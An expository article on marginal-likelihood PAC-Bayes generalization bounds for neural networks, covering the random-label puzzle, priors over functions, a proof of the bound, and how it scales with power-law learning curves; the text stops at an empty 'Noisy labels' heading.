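# Marginal-likelihood PAC-Bayes bounds as measures of inductive bias in neural networks

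## What it means for random weights to fit the data

A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights so that the network's outputs match the labels of a collection of examples, and the network generalizes if it also labels new examples correctly. A marginal-likelihood PAC-Bayes bound (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") is an upper limit on a network's error on new examples. The main quantity in the bound is the probability that an untrained network with randomly drawn weights labels every training example correctly. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, estimated this probability for image-recognition networks and used it in a theorem that goes back to David McAllester's work of the late 1990s. Valle-Pérez and Louis (2020),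 in *Generalization bounds for deep learning*, extended the theorem and named the bound.

Studying untrained networks to understand trained ones makes more sense once one sees how the older explanations of generalization fail.

### The random-label puzzle

Learning theorists have traditionally explained good performance on new data by limits on what a learner can express. If a learner can choose among only a few functions, and one of them labels a long run of examples correctly, the fit is unlikely to be luck. In the simplest version of the argument, the learner chooses from a finite set of N functions, and a function that labels all m training examples correctly has, with high probability, an error of at most about (ln N)/m. This bound is uninformative if the set contains every pattern of 0s and 1s on the training inputs. The set then has at least 2^m functions, so the bound is at least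 ln 2, or about 0.69, which is worse than the 0.5 error expected from coin flipping. For infinite sets, theorists replace the count with the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of inputs on which the learner can produce every pattern of labels, but the resulting bound is uninformative in the same case.

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, showed that ordinary networks can fit labels that have no relation to the images. They gave random labels to the training images of CIFAR10, a standard collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, and trained several standard networks to fit them. The table gives their figures for three networks trained without weight decay (a penalty on large weights) or random cropping of the images.

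| Network | Number of weights | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100.0% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet (convolutional) | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Fully connected, three layers of 512 units | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100.0% | 10.48% |

Guessing gives 10% accuracy on CIFAR10. Networks fit random labels without special settings, and training took only a small constant factor longer than with true labels. On ImageNet, a much larger dataset, a network reached 95.20% training accuracy on about a million random labels from 1,000 categories. When Zhang and colleagues randomized only some of the CIFAR10 labels, test error rose steadily with the share randomized.

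The number of weights does not explain these results, since the network with the most weights has the lowest test accuracy on the true labels. Along a row, the small Inception network has the same number of weights and can express the same functions in both conditions, yet it classifies about 86% of new images correctly when trained on the true labels and about 10% in the other condition. Any bound that depends only on the network has the same value in both conditions, so if it is valid, it must allow for an error of 90%, which makes it useless for the true labels. Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of functions can match random labels on the given inputs, has the same problem. As Valle-Pérez and Louis point out, it takes the inputs into account but not the labels that the network has to learn.

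Explicit regularization explains only a small part of the small Inception network's success. With weight decay and random cropping, the network reached 89.05% accuracy, about three points more than without them.

Ten years later, the puzzle is much the same. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, describe learning algorithms that generalize well even though they neither choose from a simple class of functions nor sacrifice fit for simplicity. They use an older distinction between restriction bias, which rules some functions out altogether, and preference bias, which ranks the functions that remain available. Networks that can fit random labels have little restriction bias, but they can still prefer some functions over others that fit the training data equally well. This preference is the sense of inductive bias that matters here.

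### From weights to functions

To express "preference" as a number, we have to separate what a network computes from the weights that produce it. Suppose there are two labels, 0 and 1. A training set S consists of m labeled inputs drawn independently from a single source. A function is the full list of labels that a network gives to all possible inputs, whatever weights produce it. The generalization error of a function, written ε, is the probability that it mislabels a new example from the same source.

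The parameter-function map takes each setting of the weights to the function the network computes. The map is many-to-one. Swapping two units in a hidden layer, together with all their connections, reorders the weights but leaves the function the same, and changing a single weight slightly often changes no labels. Some functions therefore occupy a large region of weight space and others a tiny one, and the approach uses each function's share of that space.

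Suppose we draw all the weights at random, usually each from a bell curve centred on zero. The prior over functions, P(f), is the probability that the resulting network computes the function f. It is called a prior because it depends only on the architecture and the distribution of the weights, not on any training labels. For very small networks, one can estimate P(f) by drawing the weights many times and counting how often each function appears, as *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) did with 10^8 draws.

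The marginal likelihood, P(S), is the probability that randomly drawn weights label every example of the training set correctly. It is the sum of P(f) over all functions f that fit S. Statisticians also call it the Bayesian evidence. To get the posterior over functions, one removes from the prior every function that does not fit S and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one. A function f that fits S therefore has posterior probability P(f)/P(S).

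A very inefficient learning algorithm makes these definitions concrete. It draws random weights, checks them against the training set, discards them if they get any label wrong, and repeats until some weights pass. The resulting function is a draw from the posterior, and the procedure needs 1/P(S) attempts on average. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) calls this procedure Guess and Check and describes the number of attempts as the size of an effective class of functions. This replaces the classical count of every function the network could express with, roughly, the number of candidates the random search tries before it succeeds on these particular data.

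### An example with eight inputs

Let the inputs be the eight strings of three binary digits, from 000 to 111. A function assigns 0 or 1 to each input, so it can be written as a string of eight labels, and there are 2^8 = 256 functions. The training set contains the first four inputs (000, 001, 010 and 011) with their labels, and the other four inputs are unseen. Whatever the training labels are, exactly 16 functions fit them, one for each way of labeling the four unseen inputs.

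A uniform prior gives every function probability 1/256, so P(S) = 16/256 = 1/16 for any training labels. The posterior is uniform over the 16 functions that fit, and on each unseen input eight of them give the label 0 and eight give 1. A learner with this prior can therefore fit any training labels, but its expected error on unseen inputs is 50%, the same as random guessing.

The second prior is lopsided. It gives probability 1/4 to the function that is 0 everywhere, 1/4 to the function that is 1 everywhere, and divides the remaining 1/2 equally among the other 254 functions, which get 1/508 each. Every function is still possible. Suppose the training labels are 0000. The all-0 function fits, and so do 15 of the others, which gives

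P(S) = 1/4 + 15/508 ≈ 0.28.

The all-0 function has about 89.4% of the posterior probability, and the 15 others share the remaining 10.6%. If the true function is constant, only those 15 can be wrong, and on average they mislabel 32/60 of the unseen inputs. The expected error on unseen inputs is then 0.106 × 32/60, or about 5.6%.

Now let the training labels be 0110. Neither constant function fits. The 16 functions that do all have the same small probability, so P(S) = 16/508 ≈ 0.031, the posterior is flat, and the expected error is back at 50%. Guess and Check would need about 3.6 attempts on average for the labels 0000 and about 32 for 0110. (These errors are for unseen inputs only. If new examples come evenly from all eight inputs, half of them are inputs with known labels, and ε is half as large in each case.)

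The example reproduces the pattern in the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, where one learner fits both sets of labels perfectly but generalizes from only one of them. Sterkenburg and colleagues report a similar explanation for real networks, proposed by Andrew Wilson and Pavel Izmailov. Wilson and Izmailov distinguish the support of a prior, meaning which functions it allows at all, from how it distributes probability among them. Wide support lets a network fit random labels, and an uneven distribution can still make it generalize on natural ones. P(S) can distinguish the two toy priors, but the number of expressible functions cannot, because it is 256 for both.

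### A match between a bias and some data

For any prior, the values of P(S) over all 16 possible sets of training labels add up to one, so P(S) should not be read as a grade for the network. The uniform prior gives each set 0.0625. The lopsided prior gives 0.28 to 0000, 0.28 to 1111 and 0.031 to each of the remaining 14, so its higher values on two sets are offset by lower values on the other 14. Valle-Pérez and Louis aptly compare choosing a prior to placing a bet.

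A third prior favors parity, the function that labels an input 1 if it contains an odd number of 1s, which gives 01101001 over the eight inputs. This prior assigns probability 1/4 each to parity and its exact opposite, and 1/508 to every other function, including the two constants. The labels 0110 then have P(S) ≈ 0.28 and, if the truth is parity, the expected error on unseen inputs is 5.6%. The labels 0000 now have P(S) ≈ 0.031 and an error of 50%. Which of the two lopsided priors is better depends on the data. If all 16 ways of completing the training labels were equally likely to be true, no prior could achieve an expected error below 50%, which is a small instance of the no-free-lunch theorems.

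A high P(S) can also accompany poor generalization. Suppose the training labels are 0000 and the true function is 00001111. The prior that favours constants still gives P(S) ≈ 0.28, but its posterior is wrong about 94% of the time on the unseen inputs, because the training set happens to contain only inputs from the half of the space labelled 0. Four examples drawn at random from all eight inputs, with repeats allowed, all have the label 0 with probability 1/16. Because such unlucky draws are possible, the PAC-Bayes theorem guarantees its bound on the error only for most training sets.

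None of this explains why natural data suit the priors of real networks. Valle Pérez and colleagues argue that random weights strongly favour simple functions and that real-world labels tend to have simple structure. Sterkenburg and colleagues are wary of such arguments. They know of no theorem that connects the simplicity of an individual function to generalization. They also note that PAC-Bayes bounds based on compression are tight only when the functions that fit the data are compressible under the chosen prior, which is an assumption about the learning problem. Their caution seems right, and it applies to P(S) too, because a large P(S) shows that a bias and a dataset match but does not explain why.

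In practice, people train networks with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) or one of its variants rather than by Guess and Check. SGD adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the error on small batches of examples. Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, describe inductive bias as a choice of prior over functions, often implicit in the architecture, and add that the optimisation algorithm brings a bias of its own. P(S) reflects only the prior, so two networks of the same design, trained on the same data by different methods, have the same P(S) even if one of them generalizes better.

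To connect random weights to trained networks, Valle Pérez and colleagues made an assumption they called informal, that SGD samples the weights with zero training error close to uniformly. This is still disputed, and Pakman and colleagues begin from earlier experiments that gave opposite answers. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, call P(S) "a simple measure of inductive bias". They regard its independence from the optimiser as both a strength and a limitation, because P(S) stays the same when the training method changes, whether the change is incidental or important. The empirical question is therefore whether P(S) predicts how trained networks generalize even though it does not depend on how they were trained.

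## The error bound and its proof

P(S) gives a provable upper bound on the error of networks drawn at random, whether or not it predicts anything about trained networks. The proof is about a page long, and its main components date from the 1990s.

### From 1997 to 2020

In 1997, Bayesian statisticians and PAC theorists worked in largely separate traditions. Bayesian methods start from a prior and work well if it suits the problem, but they offer no guarantee if it does not. PAC theorists wanted guarantees that hold for any source of data, and the classical PAC guarantees treat all the functions a learner could choose alike. *A PAC Analysis of a Bayesian Estimator* (Shawe-Taylor and Williamson, 1997) combined the two approaches. The key quantity in its bound is the volume of a ball of weights that lies entirely inside the region of zero training error, and a larger volume gives a better guarantee.

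Their work inspired David McAllester to prove his own bounds in *Some PAC-Bayesian Theorems* (1998). Alquier (2021) credits both papers with the original PAC-Bayes bounds, though Valle-Pérez and Louis regard the 1997 analysis as distinct. McAllester's theorems hold for any prior over any set of functions. In the journal version, McAllester (1999) explains that he wanted users to be able to put knowledge about the problem into the prior and still have a guarantee if that knowledge is wrong.

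One of the simplest bounds in this family improves on the (ln N)/m bound for a set of N functions. With probability at least 1 − δ over training sets, every function f that fits all m examples has an error of at most

[ln(1/P(f)) + ln(1/δ)] / m.

If the prior is uniform over a finite set of functions, ln(1/P(f)) is the natural log of the number of functions. Under a non-uniform prior, functions with higher probability get a tighter bound. The bound can be weak when there are many possible inputs, as with images, because f specifies a label for every one of them. Under a uniform prior over every labelling of N inputs, ln(1/P(f)) equals N ln 2, however few of those inputs are in the training set. Replacing P(f) with P(S), the total probability of all the functions that fit the training set, reduces this term to m ln 2 for m training inputs. The new guarantee covers most of the functions that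 fit, rather than all of them.

McAllester's later bounds, from 1999 on, mostly limit the average error of a distribution over functions. John Langford and Matthias Seeger tightened them in 2001. In *An Improved Predictive Accuracy Bound for Averaging Classifiers*, they and Nimrod Megiddo applied a bound of this kind to classifiers that vote, and presented it as a justification for Bayesian classification, among other methods. Valle Pérez and colleagues specialized the 2001 theorem to learners that fit the training set perfectly, using the prior over functions that random weights produce. Their result still concerned an average, but Valle-Pérez and Louis later used McAllester's 1998 method to bound the error of an individual draw.

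### The statement

Suppose there are two labels, and someone collects m examples independently from one source and then draws a function from the posterior. Theorem 5.1 of Valle-Pérez and Louis gives

−ln(1 − ε) < [ln(1/P(S)) + ln m + ln(1/δ) + ln(1/γ)] / (m − 1).

The left side is close to ε when the error is small (0.051 for an error of 5%) and rises to 0.693 for an error of 50%. If the right side is B, the bound on ε itself is 1 − e^(−B).

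The bound has two confidence levels because the training set and the function are both drawn at random. The probability of drawing a training set unrepresentative enough to invalidate the guarantee is at most δ. Given an acceptable training set, the probability of drawing one of the few functions in the posterior that fit it but have high error is at most γ. Nobody can tell from the training set alone whether either has happened. The bound depends on δ and γ only through their logarithms, so lowering both from 1% to one in a million adds only 18.4 to the numerator.

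### The proof in four steps

A fixed function with error ε labels m independent examples correctly with probability (1 − ε)^m. A function with 5% error, for example, gets 100 examples right about 0.6% of the time. (Appendix A.1 of the paper prints the exponent as −m, which would make the probability greater than one, but the next line of the proof uses the right sign.) For a small number t, any function with −ln(1 − ε) ≥ ln(1/t)/m has a large enough error that it fits a random training set with probability at most t. We will call such a function "lucky" on any training set that it fits.

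Different functions are lucky on different training sets, but the user has one training set and wants to know about nearly all functions. We can picture a table with a row for each function, weighted by P(f), and a column for each possible training set, weighted by its probability. We mark a cell if its function is lucky on its training set. The marks fill at most a share t of each row, so they fill at most a share t of the whole table. The columns that are more than t/δ full therefore have a total weight of at most δ. For all other training sets, the lucky functions have a combined prior probability of at most t/δ.

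This would be enough if t could be the same for every training set. The third step, however, needs a level that depends on P(S), and P(S) varies from one training set to another. McAllester's quantifier reversal lemma deals with the problem. Its name comes from the change of order from "for every function, for most training sets" to "for most training sets, for most functions". Choose any β between 0 and 1. With probability at least 1 − δ over training sets, the following is true for all η > 0 at once: apart from exceptions with a total prior probability of at most η, every function that fits S satisfies

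−ln(1 − ε) < ln(1/(ηβδ)) / ((1 − β)m).

Valle-Pérez and Louis write α for the quantity called η here, but they also use α for the exponent of a learning curve, the rate at which error falls as the training set grows. Simple averaging, as in the table, gives the same expression without β for a single value of η, and adding β makes the bound hold for all values of η at once.

The third step goes from the prior to the posterior. Exceptions with total prior probability at most η make up at most η/P(S) of the posterior. Setting η = γP(S) keeps this share at or below γ, and the logarithm becomes ln(1/P(S)) + ln(1/γ) + ln(1/β) + ln(1/δ), which brings the marginal likelihood P(S) into the bound. If P(S) is small, the posterior covers only a small part of the prior, so exceptions with little prior probability can make up much of the posterior.

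Finally, we set β = 1/m, which turns ln(1/β) into ln m and (1 − β)m into m − 1. Setting β = 1/2 would reduce ln m to ln 2, but the factor 1 − β would double the whole bound, including the main term. Andreas Maurer's *A Note on the PAC Bayesian Theorem* (2004) describes the same trade-off for general PAC-Bayes bounds, where multiplying the main term by a constant above one removes the logarithm of the training set size. This is a poor trade whenever the main term grows faster than the logarithm.

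When every function in the posterior fits S perfectly, a more direct calculation avoids even this small cost. Give each function that fits S the score (1 − ε)^(−m) and every other function the score 0. Since a function fits with probability (1 − ε)^m, its average score over training sets is 1, or 0 if its error is 100%. The prior average of the scores therefore has a mean of at most 1. Markov's inequality states that a non-negative quantity reaches k times its mean with probability at most 1/k, so the prior average is below 1/δ with probability at least 1 − δ. Dividing by P(S) gives the posterior average, which is then below 1/(δP(S)). Applying Markov's inequality again, this time to the draw from the posterior, gives a score below 1/(γδP(S)) with probability at least 1 − γ. Taking logarithms,

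−ln(1 − ε) < [ln(1/P(S)) + ln(1/δ) + ln(1/γ)] / m.

The ln m and the m − 1 are artifacts of the proof method, and the difference they make is tiny for large training sets.

### What the bound is worth in numbers

Let m = 10,000 and δ = γ = 0.01. The three minor terms add up to 9.2 + 4.6 + 4.6 = 18.4. If ln(1/P(S)) = 2,000, the right side is 2,018.4/9,999 ≈ 0.202, and the error bound is about 18.3%. The direct calculation gives 18.2%.

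P(S) is then around 10^(−869), so small that Guess and Check would never finish. But this is the probability of getting all 10,000 labels right, and its 10,000th root is about 0.82. Apart from minor terms, this root is the theorem's lower bound on accuracy on new examples. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, give the rough version P(S) ≲ e^(−mε), which is close to the full bound when the error is small.

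| ln(1/P(S)) | P(S)^(1/m) | Upper limit on ε |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.990 | 1.2% |
| 500 | 0.951 | 5.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.905 | 9.7% |
| 2,000 | 0.819 | 18.3% |
| 4,000 | 0.670 | 33.1% |
| 6,931 | 0.500 | 50.1% |

*All rows: m = 10,000 and δ = γ = 0.01.*

The last row is the uniform prior, for which every new label halves the probability, so P(S) = 2^(−m). The limit is then the error rate of coin flipping, as it should be for a learner with no preferences. A prior that assigns the observed labels a probability below 2^(−m) gives a higher limit. Theorists usually call a bound vacuous if it exceeds 100%, but 1 − e^(−B) is below 100% for any B, so the useful threshold for two labels is 50%.

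With few training examples, the minor terms dominate the bound. In the example with eight inputs, the prior that favours constant functions gave the labels 0000 a probability of 0.28. With that value, m = 4 and δ = γ = 0.1, the theorem gives an error bound of 91%, which is useless.

The 2018 version of the theorem bounds the average error over the posterior, with ln(2m/δ) in place of the three minor terms. When ln(1/P(S)) = 2,000, this average is at most 18.2%, which implies only that at most half the draws from the posterior have errors of 36.5% or more. The 2020 theorem adds a bound on individual draws, at least 99% of which have errors below 18.3% in the same example.

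### The posterior's distance from the prior

Most PAC-Bayes bounds contain a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence where this one has ln(1/P(S)). The KL divergence measures how far a distribution Q departs from a prior P:

KL(Q‖P) = Σ Q(f) ln(Q(f)/P(f)), summed over functions f.

If Q is the posterior, the ratio Q(f)/P(f) is 1/P(S) wherever Q(f) is not zero, so the sum is ln(1/P(S)). In the example with eight inputs and the labels 0000, the divergence is ln 16 ≈ 2.77 for the uniform prior and about 1.27 for the prior that favours constants. The divergence is smaller when the prior gives more probability to functions that fit the data.

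The posterior is also the cheapest way to fit the data perfectly. For any other distribution R over the functions that fit S, the same algebra gives

KL(R‖P) = ln(1/P(S)) + KL(R‖Q),

and the last term is positive unless R equals Q. The theorem of Langford and Seeger holds for all distributions at once, including ones that a learner picks after seeing the data. For a given prior over functions and zero training error, none of them gives a smaller value than the posterior.

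Zero training error also allows a tighter form of the bound. *Studying generalization in deep learning via PAC-Bayes* (Džiugaitė, Roy and colleagues, 2019) begins from a common general version, in which the average error is at most the training error plus the square root of (KL + ln(m/δ))/(2m). With the same m and δ, this version gives a limit of about 32% for a divergence of 2,000 and 7.5% for a divergence of 100, compared with 18% and 1.2% from the zero-error bound. The square root appears because an error rate measured on a sample can fluctuate considerably around its true value. When the measured rate is exactly zero, large true rates become unlikely much faster as m grows, and the limit falls in proportion to 1/m for a fixed divergence.

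### Functions and weights

So far, P and Q have been distributions over functions. Most PAC-Bayes work on neural networks instead uses distributions over weights, written here as P_w and Q_w. Each determines a distribution over functions through the parameter-function map. Valle-Pérez and Louis prove that the divergence between these distributions over functions never exceeds the divergence between P_w and Q_w.

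To see why, split the choice of weights w into two parts: first the function f that they compute, then the particular weights among all those that compute f. Probabilities multiply, so logarithms of ratios add:

ln(Q_w(w)/P_w(w)) = ln(Q(f)/P(f)) + ln(Q_w(w|f)/P_w(w|f)).

Averaging both sides over Q_w gives

KL(Q_w‖P_w) = KL(Q‖P) + the average, over functions drawn from Q, of KL(Q_w(·|f)‖P_w(·|f)).

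The last term is an average of divergences, and a divergence is never negative, so the inequality follows. (The proof in the paper applies Jensen's inequality, which gives the inequality without displaying the leftover term.)

The leftover term is the extra divergence that comes from choosing particular weights when others would compute the same function. Suppose weight space consists of eight equally likely cells, and four of them compute the function f. A distribution concentrated on one of those four has a divergence of ln 8 ≈ 2.08 from the prior over weights. The corresponding distribution over functions puts all its probability on f, which has prior probability 1/2, so its divergence is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. The leftover term is the difference, ln 4, which comes from choosing one of four interchangeable cells.

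In real networks the waste can be large. A hidden layer of 512 units has 512! orderings, all of which compute the same function. If the prior treats the units alike and the reordered copies do not overlap, a distribution around one copy has a divergence larger by ln(512!) ≈ 2,686 than a distribution spread equally over all of them. This difference is larger than the main term in the 18% example.

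Equality holds for the exact posterior over weights, because Guess and Check preserves the prior's proportions within each function's region. The advantage therefore comes from covering the whole region of weight space where training error is zero. Working with functions provides that coverage without requiring a description of the region.

PAC-Bayes bounds for trained networks usually take Q_w to be a Gaussian centred on the trained weights and the prior to be a Gaussian centred on the origin. If both have standard deviation σ, the divergence is the sum of the squared weights divided by 2σ². For a million weights of typical size σ, this is 500,000, or 50 per training example when m = 10,000. A wider Q_w has a smaller divergence, but networks drawn from it begin to mislabel the training set.

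Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy made progress on this problem in 2017 by adjusting the Gaussian to minimise the bound itself. Valle-Pérez and Louis single out the result because the bounds were below 100%, unlike most earlier bounds of this type. Dziugaite and Roy bounded the average error of randomly perturbed copies of the trained network rather than the error of the network itself.

In 2019 Džiugaitė and colleagues attributed most of the remaining looseness to badly chosen priors. A bound on the network that SGD finds needs a posterior concentrated around that network and a prior that puts enough probability in the same region, which is hard to arrange without knowing the data. For a given learning method, the best prior is the average of the posteriors it would produce over all possible training sets, but computing it requires knowing the data distribution. A common compromise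 is to learn the prior from part of the data and apply the bound to the rest. These bounds at least concern weights that training found, whereas P(S) covers every way of fitting the data, whether or not training would find it.

### What the theorem covers

The guarantee applies to a random draw from the exact posterior, which practitioners do not produce. Valle-Pérez and Louis suggest that SGD need not imitate the posterior very closely, because the bound holds for almost all of the zero-error region. Suppose an optimiser ends in any given set of functions at most K times as often as a posterior draw does. The probability of a bad outcome is then at most Kγ, and replacing γ by γ/K restores the original confidence but adds ln K to the numerator of the bound. Even K = e^200 raises the bound in the example only from 18.3% to 19.9%. However, the theorem supplies no value of K for SGD, and an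 optimiser that always returned one function with minuscule posterior probability would have a K large enough to destroy the guarantee. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether trained networks resemble posterior draws.

The theorem also assumes realizable data, meaning that some function with positive prior probability matches every label, but a weaker assumption is enough for the proof. A function with error ε fits m independent examples with probability (1 − ε)^m even if the labels are noisy, provided that ε is measured against labels from the same noisy source. Realizability ensures that some function always fits, so P(S) is positive and a posterior exists. If the labels are coin flips, every function has an error of 50%, and the theorem can hold only because P(S) is then tiny for most training sets.

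Valle-Pérez and Louis also restrict the theorem to binary classification. They think it could probably be extended to several classes, though computing P(S) would be harder. The proof works unchanged for several classes, because none of its steps depends on the number of labels. With ten classes and a uniform prior, P(S) is 10^(−m) and the error bound is near 90%, which is again the error rate of random guessing.

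The last assumption, that the prior is fixed before anyone sees the training set, is easy to violate without noticing. For neural networks, it means choosing the architecture and the distribution of the random weights in advance. Someone who compares 19 architectures and reports the lowest bound can keep the guarantee by dividing δ by 19, which adds about 2.9 to the numerator, as long as the list was complete before anyone saw the training set. But researchers have refined architectures for years on the same few image collections, so a prior based on those architectures is not strictly independent of CIFAR10, and no simple correction to δ accounts for this.

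### Two-sided bounds and the objection to them

In 2019 Vaishnavh Nagarajan and Zico Kolter argued that two-sided uniform bounds cannot explain why networks trained by SGD generalize. Such bounds limit the gap between training error and true error in either direction, and the same limit has to hold for every function the learner might return.

Roughly, Nagarajan and Kolter argue that a uniform two-sided bound can be close to 100% even when the network generalizes well. Suppose that for nearly every training set S there is another training set T on which the function learned from S gets almost every label wrong, although its error on new examples is tiny. The gap between that function's error on T and its true error is then close to 100%. A uniform two-sided bound has to hold for such pairs of function and training set, so it must be close to 100% as well. Nagarajan and Kolter constructed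 synthetic data for which the tightest bounds of this kind are very loose.

The marginal-likelihood bound does not have to allow for such pairs, because it applies only to functions that fit the training set, and the function learned from S does not fit T. Its proof covers functions with a high error that happen to fit the training set, not functions with a low error that happen to do badly on T. The value of the bound also depends directly on the training set through P(S), whereas the criticized bounds depend on it at most through the function that the learner returns.

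Valle-Pérez and Louis add that the proof must assume zero training error from the start, because setting it to zero at the end of a general two-sided theorem leaves the weakness in place. The 2018 version of the bound did come from a general theorem in this way, but it bounds an average over the posterior, whereas Nagarajan and Kolter's extension of their argument to PAC-Bayes concerns bounds on a single network. Even when the objection does not apply, how tight the bound is on their synthetic data, or any other data, depends on how large P(S) is.

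## Why the probability falls with harder data and larger training sets

Adding an example to the training set can lower P(S) but not raise it, because every network that fits the larger set also fits the smaller one. The bound can still improve, because it divides ln(1/P(S)) by the number of examples. It improves if the labels already in the training set predict the next one well enough.

### The cost of each label

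Put the m training examples in any order. Let p_i be the probability that a draw from the posterior, given the first i − 1 examples, mislabels example i. The probability of fitting the first i examples is then the probability of fitting the first i − 1, multiplied by 1 − p_i. Multiplying all these factors and taking logarithms gives

ln(1/P(S)) = Σ −ln(1 − p_i), summed from i = 1 to m.

Each term is the negative log probability of one label, in nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The term is 0.105 nats if the label's probability under the posterior was 0.9, 0.693 nats if it was 0.5, and 2.303 nats if it was 0.1.

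In the example with eight inputs and the prior that favours constant functions, the training labels 0000 contribute 0.69, 0.29, 0.18 and 0.11 nats, which add up to the divergence of 1.27 found earlier. The first label has a probability of 50%, and each further 0 makes the all-0 function more probable. For the labels 0110, the second label contributes 1.38 nats, because after a single 0 the posterior gives another 0 a probability of 75%. The other three labels contribute 0.69 nats each.

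Apart from the minor terms, the right side of the bound is the average log loss per label. A label that posterior draws get wrong with probability p has a log loss of −ln(1 − p), which is never less than p. On average over training sets, the log loss per label is therefore at least the mean error of posterior draws over all training set sizes from 0 to m − 1. The bound reflects the average height of the whole learning curve, which plots error against training set size, but it limits the error only at the right-hand end. If the curve slopes down, the higher errors at smaller sizes keep the bound above the current error.

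The order of the examples changes the individual log-probabilities but not their sum. Fong and Holmes (2019), in *On the marginal likelihood and cross-validation*, use this fact to connect the marginal likelihood with cross-validation, which holds out part of the data, trains on the rest and scores predictions on the held-out part. Averaged over all orders, the i-th term is the log-probability of one example's label when predicted from i − 1 other examples, which is what cross-validation measures when it holds out m − i + 1 examples. The log of P(S) is therefore the sum of the cross-validation scores over every possible size of the held-out set, if the score is the log of the probability given to the correct label. The largest held-out set is the entire dataset, which leaves nothing to train on, and *A Parsimonious Tour of Bayesian Model Uncertainty* (2019) calls it "a bit odd" to include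 validation sets that large.

### Learning curves that follow a power law

Valle-Pérez and Louis work out how P(S) behaves when the average error follows a power law, ε ≈ b·m^(−α), with α between 0 and 1. They assume this power law mainly on the basis of experiments. They also cite a 2019 proof by Stefano Spigler and colleagues, but it covers only Gaussian processes (random functions whose values are jointly Gaussian) with inputs on a lattice.

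Their Lemma 6.3 relates the expected value of −ln(1 − p), the log loss on the next label, to the current error ε. It assumes that the average error tends to zero and that p never exceeds some constant E below 1, so the posterior always gives the correct label a probability of at least 1 − E. The loss is at least p, as before. Because the graph of −ln(1 − p) curves upwards, it lies below the straight line joining its endpoints at 0 and E. The loss is therefore at most p multiplied by ln(1/(1 − E))/E, which is about 4.65p for E = 0.99. After averaging, the expected loss lies between ε and a fixed multiple of ε.

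The lemma makes a slightly stronger claim, that the ratio of cost to error converges to a constant C, but the proof in the paper's appendix shows only that the ratio stays between two constants. This is enough to preserve the exponent, though the formulas below assume that C exists.

Theorem 6.4 adds up the costs. The sum of b·i^(−α) from i = 1 to m is close to the area under the curve, b·m^(1−α)/(1 − α), so on average over training sets

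ln(1/P(S)) ≈ C·b·m^(1−α)/(1 − α).

Dividing by m gives C·b·m^(−α)/(1 − α), which is the error multiplied by C/(1 − α). The bound therefore falls with the same exponent as the error. Its minor terms, of order (ln m)/m, become negligible because they shrink faster than m^(−α).

Let α = 0.3, b = 1 and C = 1. At m = 10,000 the error is 6.3% and ln(1/P(S)) is about 901, or 0.090 nats per label, which is 1.43 times the error. With the minor terms included and δ = γ = 0.01, the theorem's upper bound on the error is 8.8%. At m = 1,000 the error is 12.6% and ln(1/P(S)) is about 180, or 0.18 nats per label. So as the training set grows tenfold, P(S) falls from about e^(−180) to e^(−901), while ln(1/P(S)) per label halves.

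| α | Error | ln(1/P(S)) | Average cost divided by error | Share of cost from the first 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 15.8% | 1,981 | 1.25 | 16% |
| 0.3 | 6.3% | 901 | 1.43 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 1.0% | 200 | 2.00 | 32% |
| 0.7 | 0.16% | 53 | 3.33 | 50% |

*All rows: m = 10,000, b = 1 and C = 1, using the approximate formula.*

Harder data flatten the learning curve, which lowers P(S). When the curve is steep, the total −ln P(S) over all labels is small, but a larger share of it comes from the early labels, so the bound is looser relative to the error. At α = 1 the total grows like ln m. For α above 1 it approaches a finite limit, and the bound cannot fall faster than 1/m however quickly the error does.

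### When a label costs more than the error

The constant C equals 1 if the variance of p, across new examples and training sets, becomes negligible compared with ε. This follows from the expansion −ln(1 − p) = p + p²/2 + p³/3 + …, where only the first term matters if p is small everywhere. The average of p² is the variance plus ε², so the condition makes it negligible compared with ε. Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a quantity can be far from its mean, covers the rare large values of p.

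Valle-Pérez and Louis describe two extremes. If p is the same for every new example, the variance of p is zero and the condition holds. If the posterior is certain to be wrong on a share ε of the inputs and right on the rest, the variance is ε(1 − ε), which is about as large as the mean, and the condition fails. They expect many real problems to fall between these extremes and consider the condition plausible. But an intermediate case still violates the condition if the variance stays at even a tenth of the mean error. To satisfy it, the remaining error has to be spread thinly over the inputs, but a good classifier is probably unsure mainly near the boundary between the classes.

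A very simple problem violates it. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the label is 1 above an unknown threshold and 0 below it, and the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere. After some examples, the posterior spreads the threshold evenly over the gap between the highest input labelled 0 and the lowest input labelled 1. A new input outside the gap costs nothing. For a new input inside the gap, a posterior draw is wrong with probability 1/3 on average, and the label costs 1/2 nat on average, so C = 1.5 for any number of examples. The error here falls like 1/m, which puts the problem outside Theorem 6.4, but the comparison of cost with error is the one in the lemma. (In this problem p can also come arbitrarily close to 1, so the lemma's assumption about E is stronger than necessary.)

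A larger C does not change the exponent of the bound, but it raises one estimate of α. Valle-Pérez and Louis also estimate α as 1 − 1/r, where r is the ratio of the bound to the error, and this formula assumes C = 1. If the true values were α = 0.3 and C = 1.5, r would be 2.14 and the estimate of α would be 0.53.

The paper describes the bound as asymptotically optimal up to a constant. On average, an upper limit on the expected error cannot be lower than that error, and for large m this bound exceeds the error by only a factor of C/(1 − α). Another bound for the same learner and data can therefore be tighter by at most that factor. The comparison covers only bounds for one learner that samples exactly from its posterior, so it gives no reason to prefer that learner or its prior to another. The factor can also matter in practice, as in the last row of the table, where the theorem gives a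 limit of about 0.7% for an error of 0.16%.

### Noisy labels

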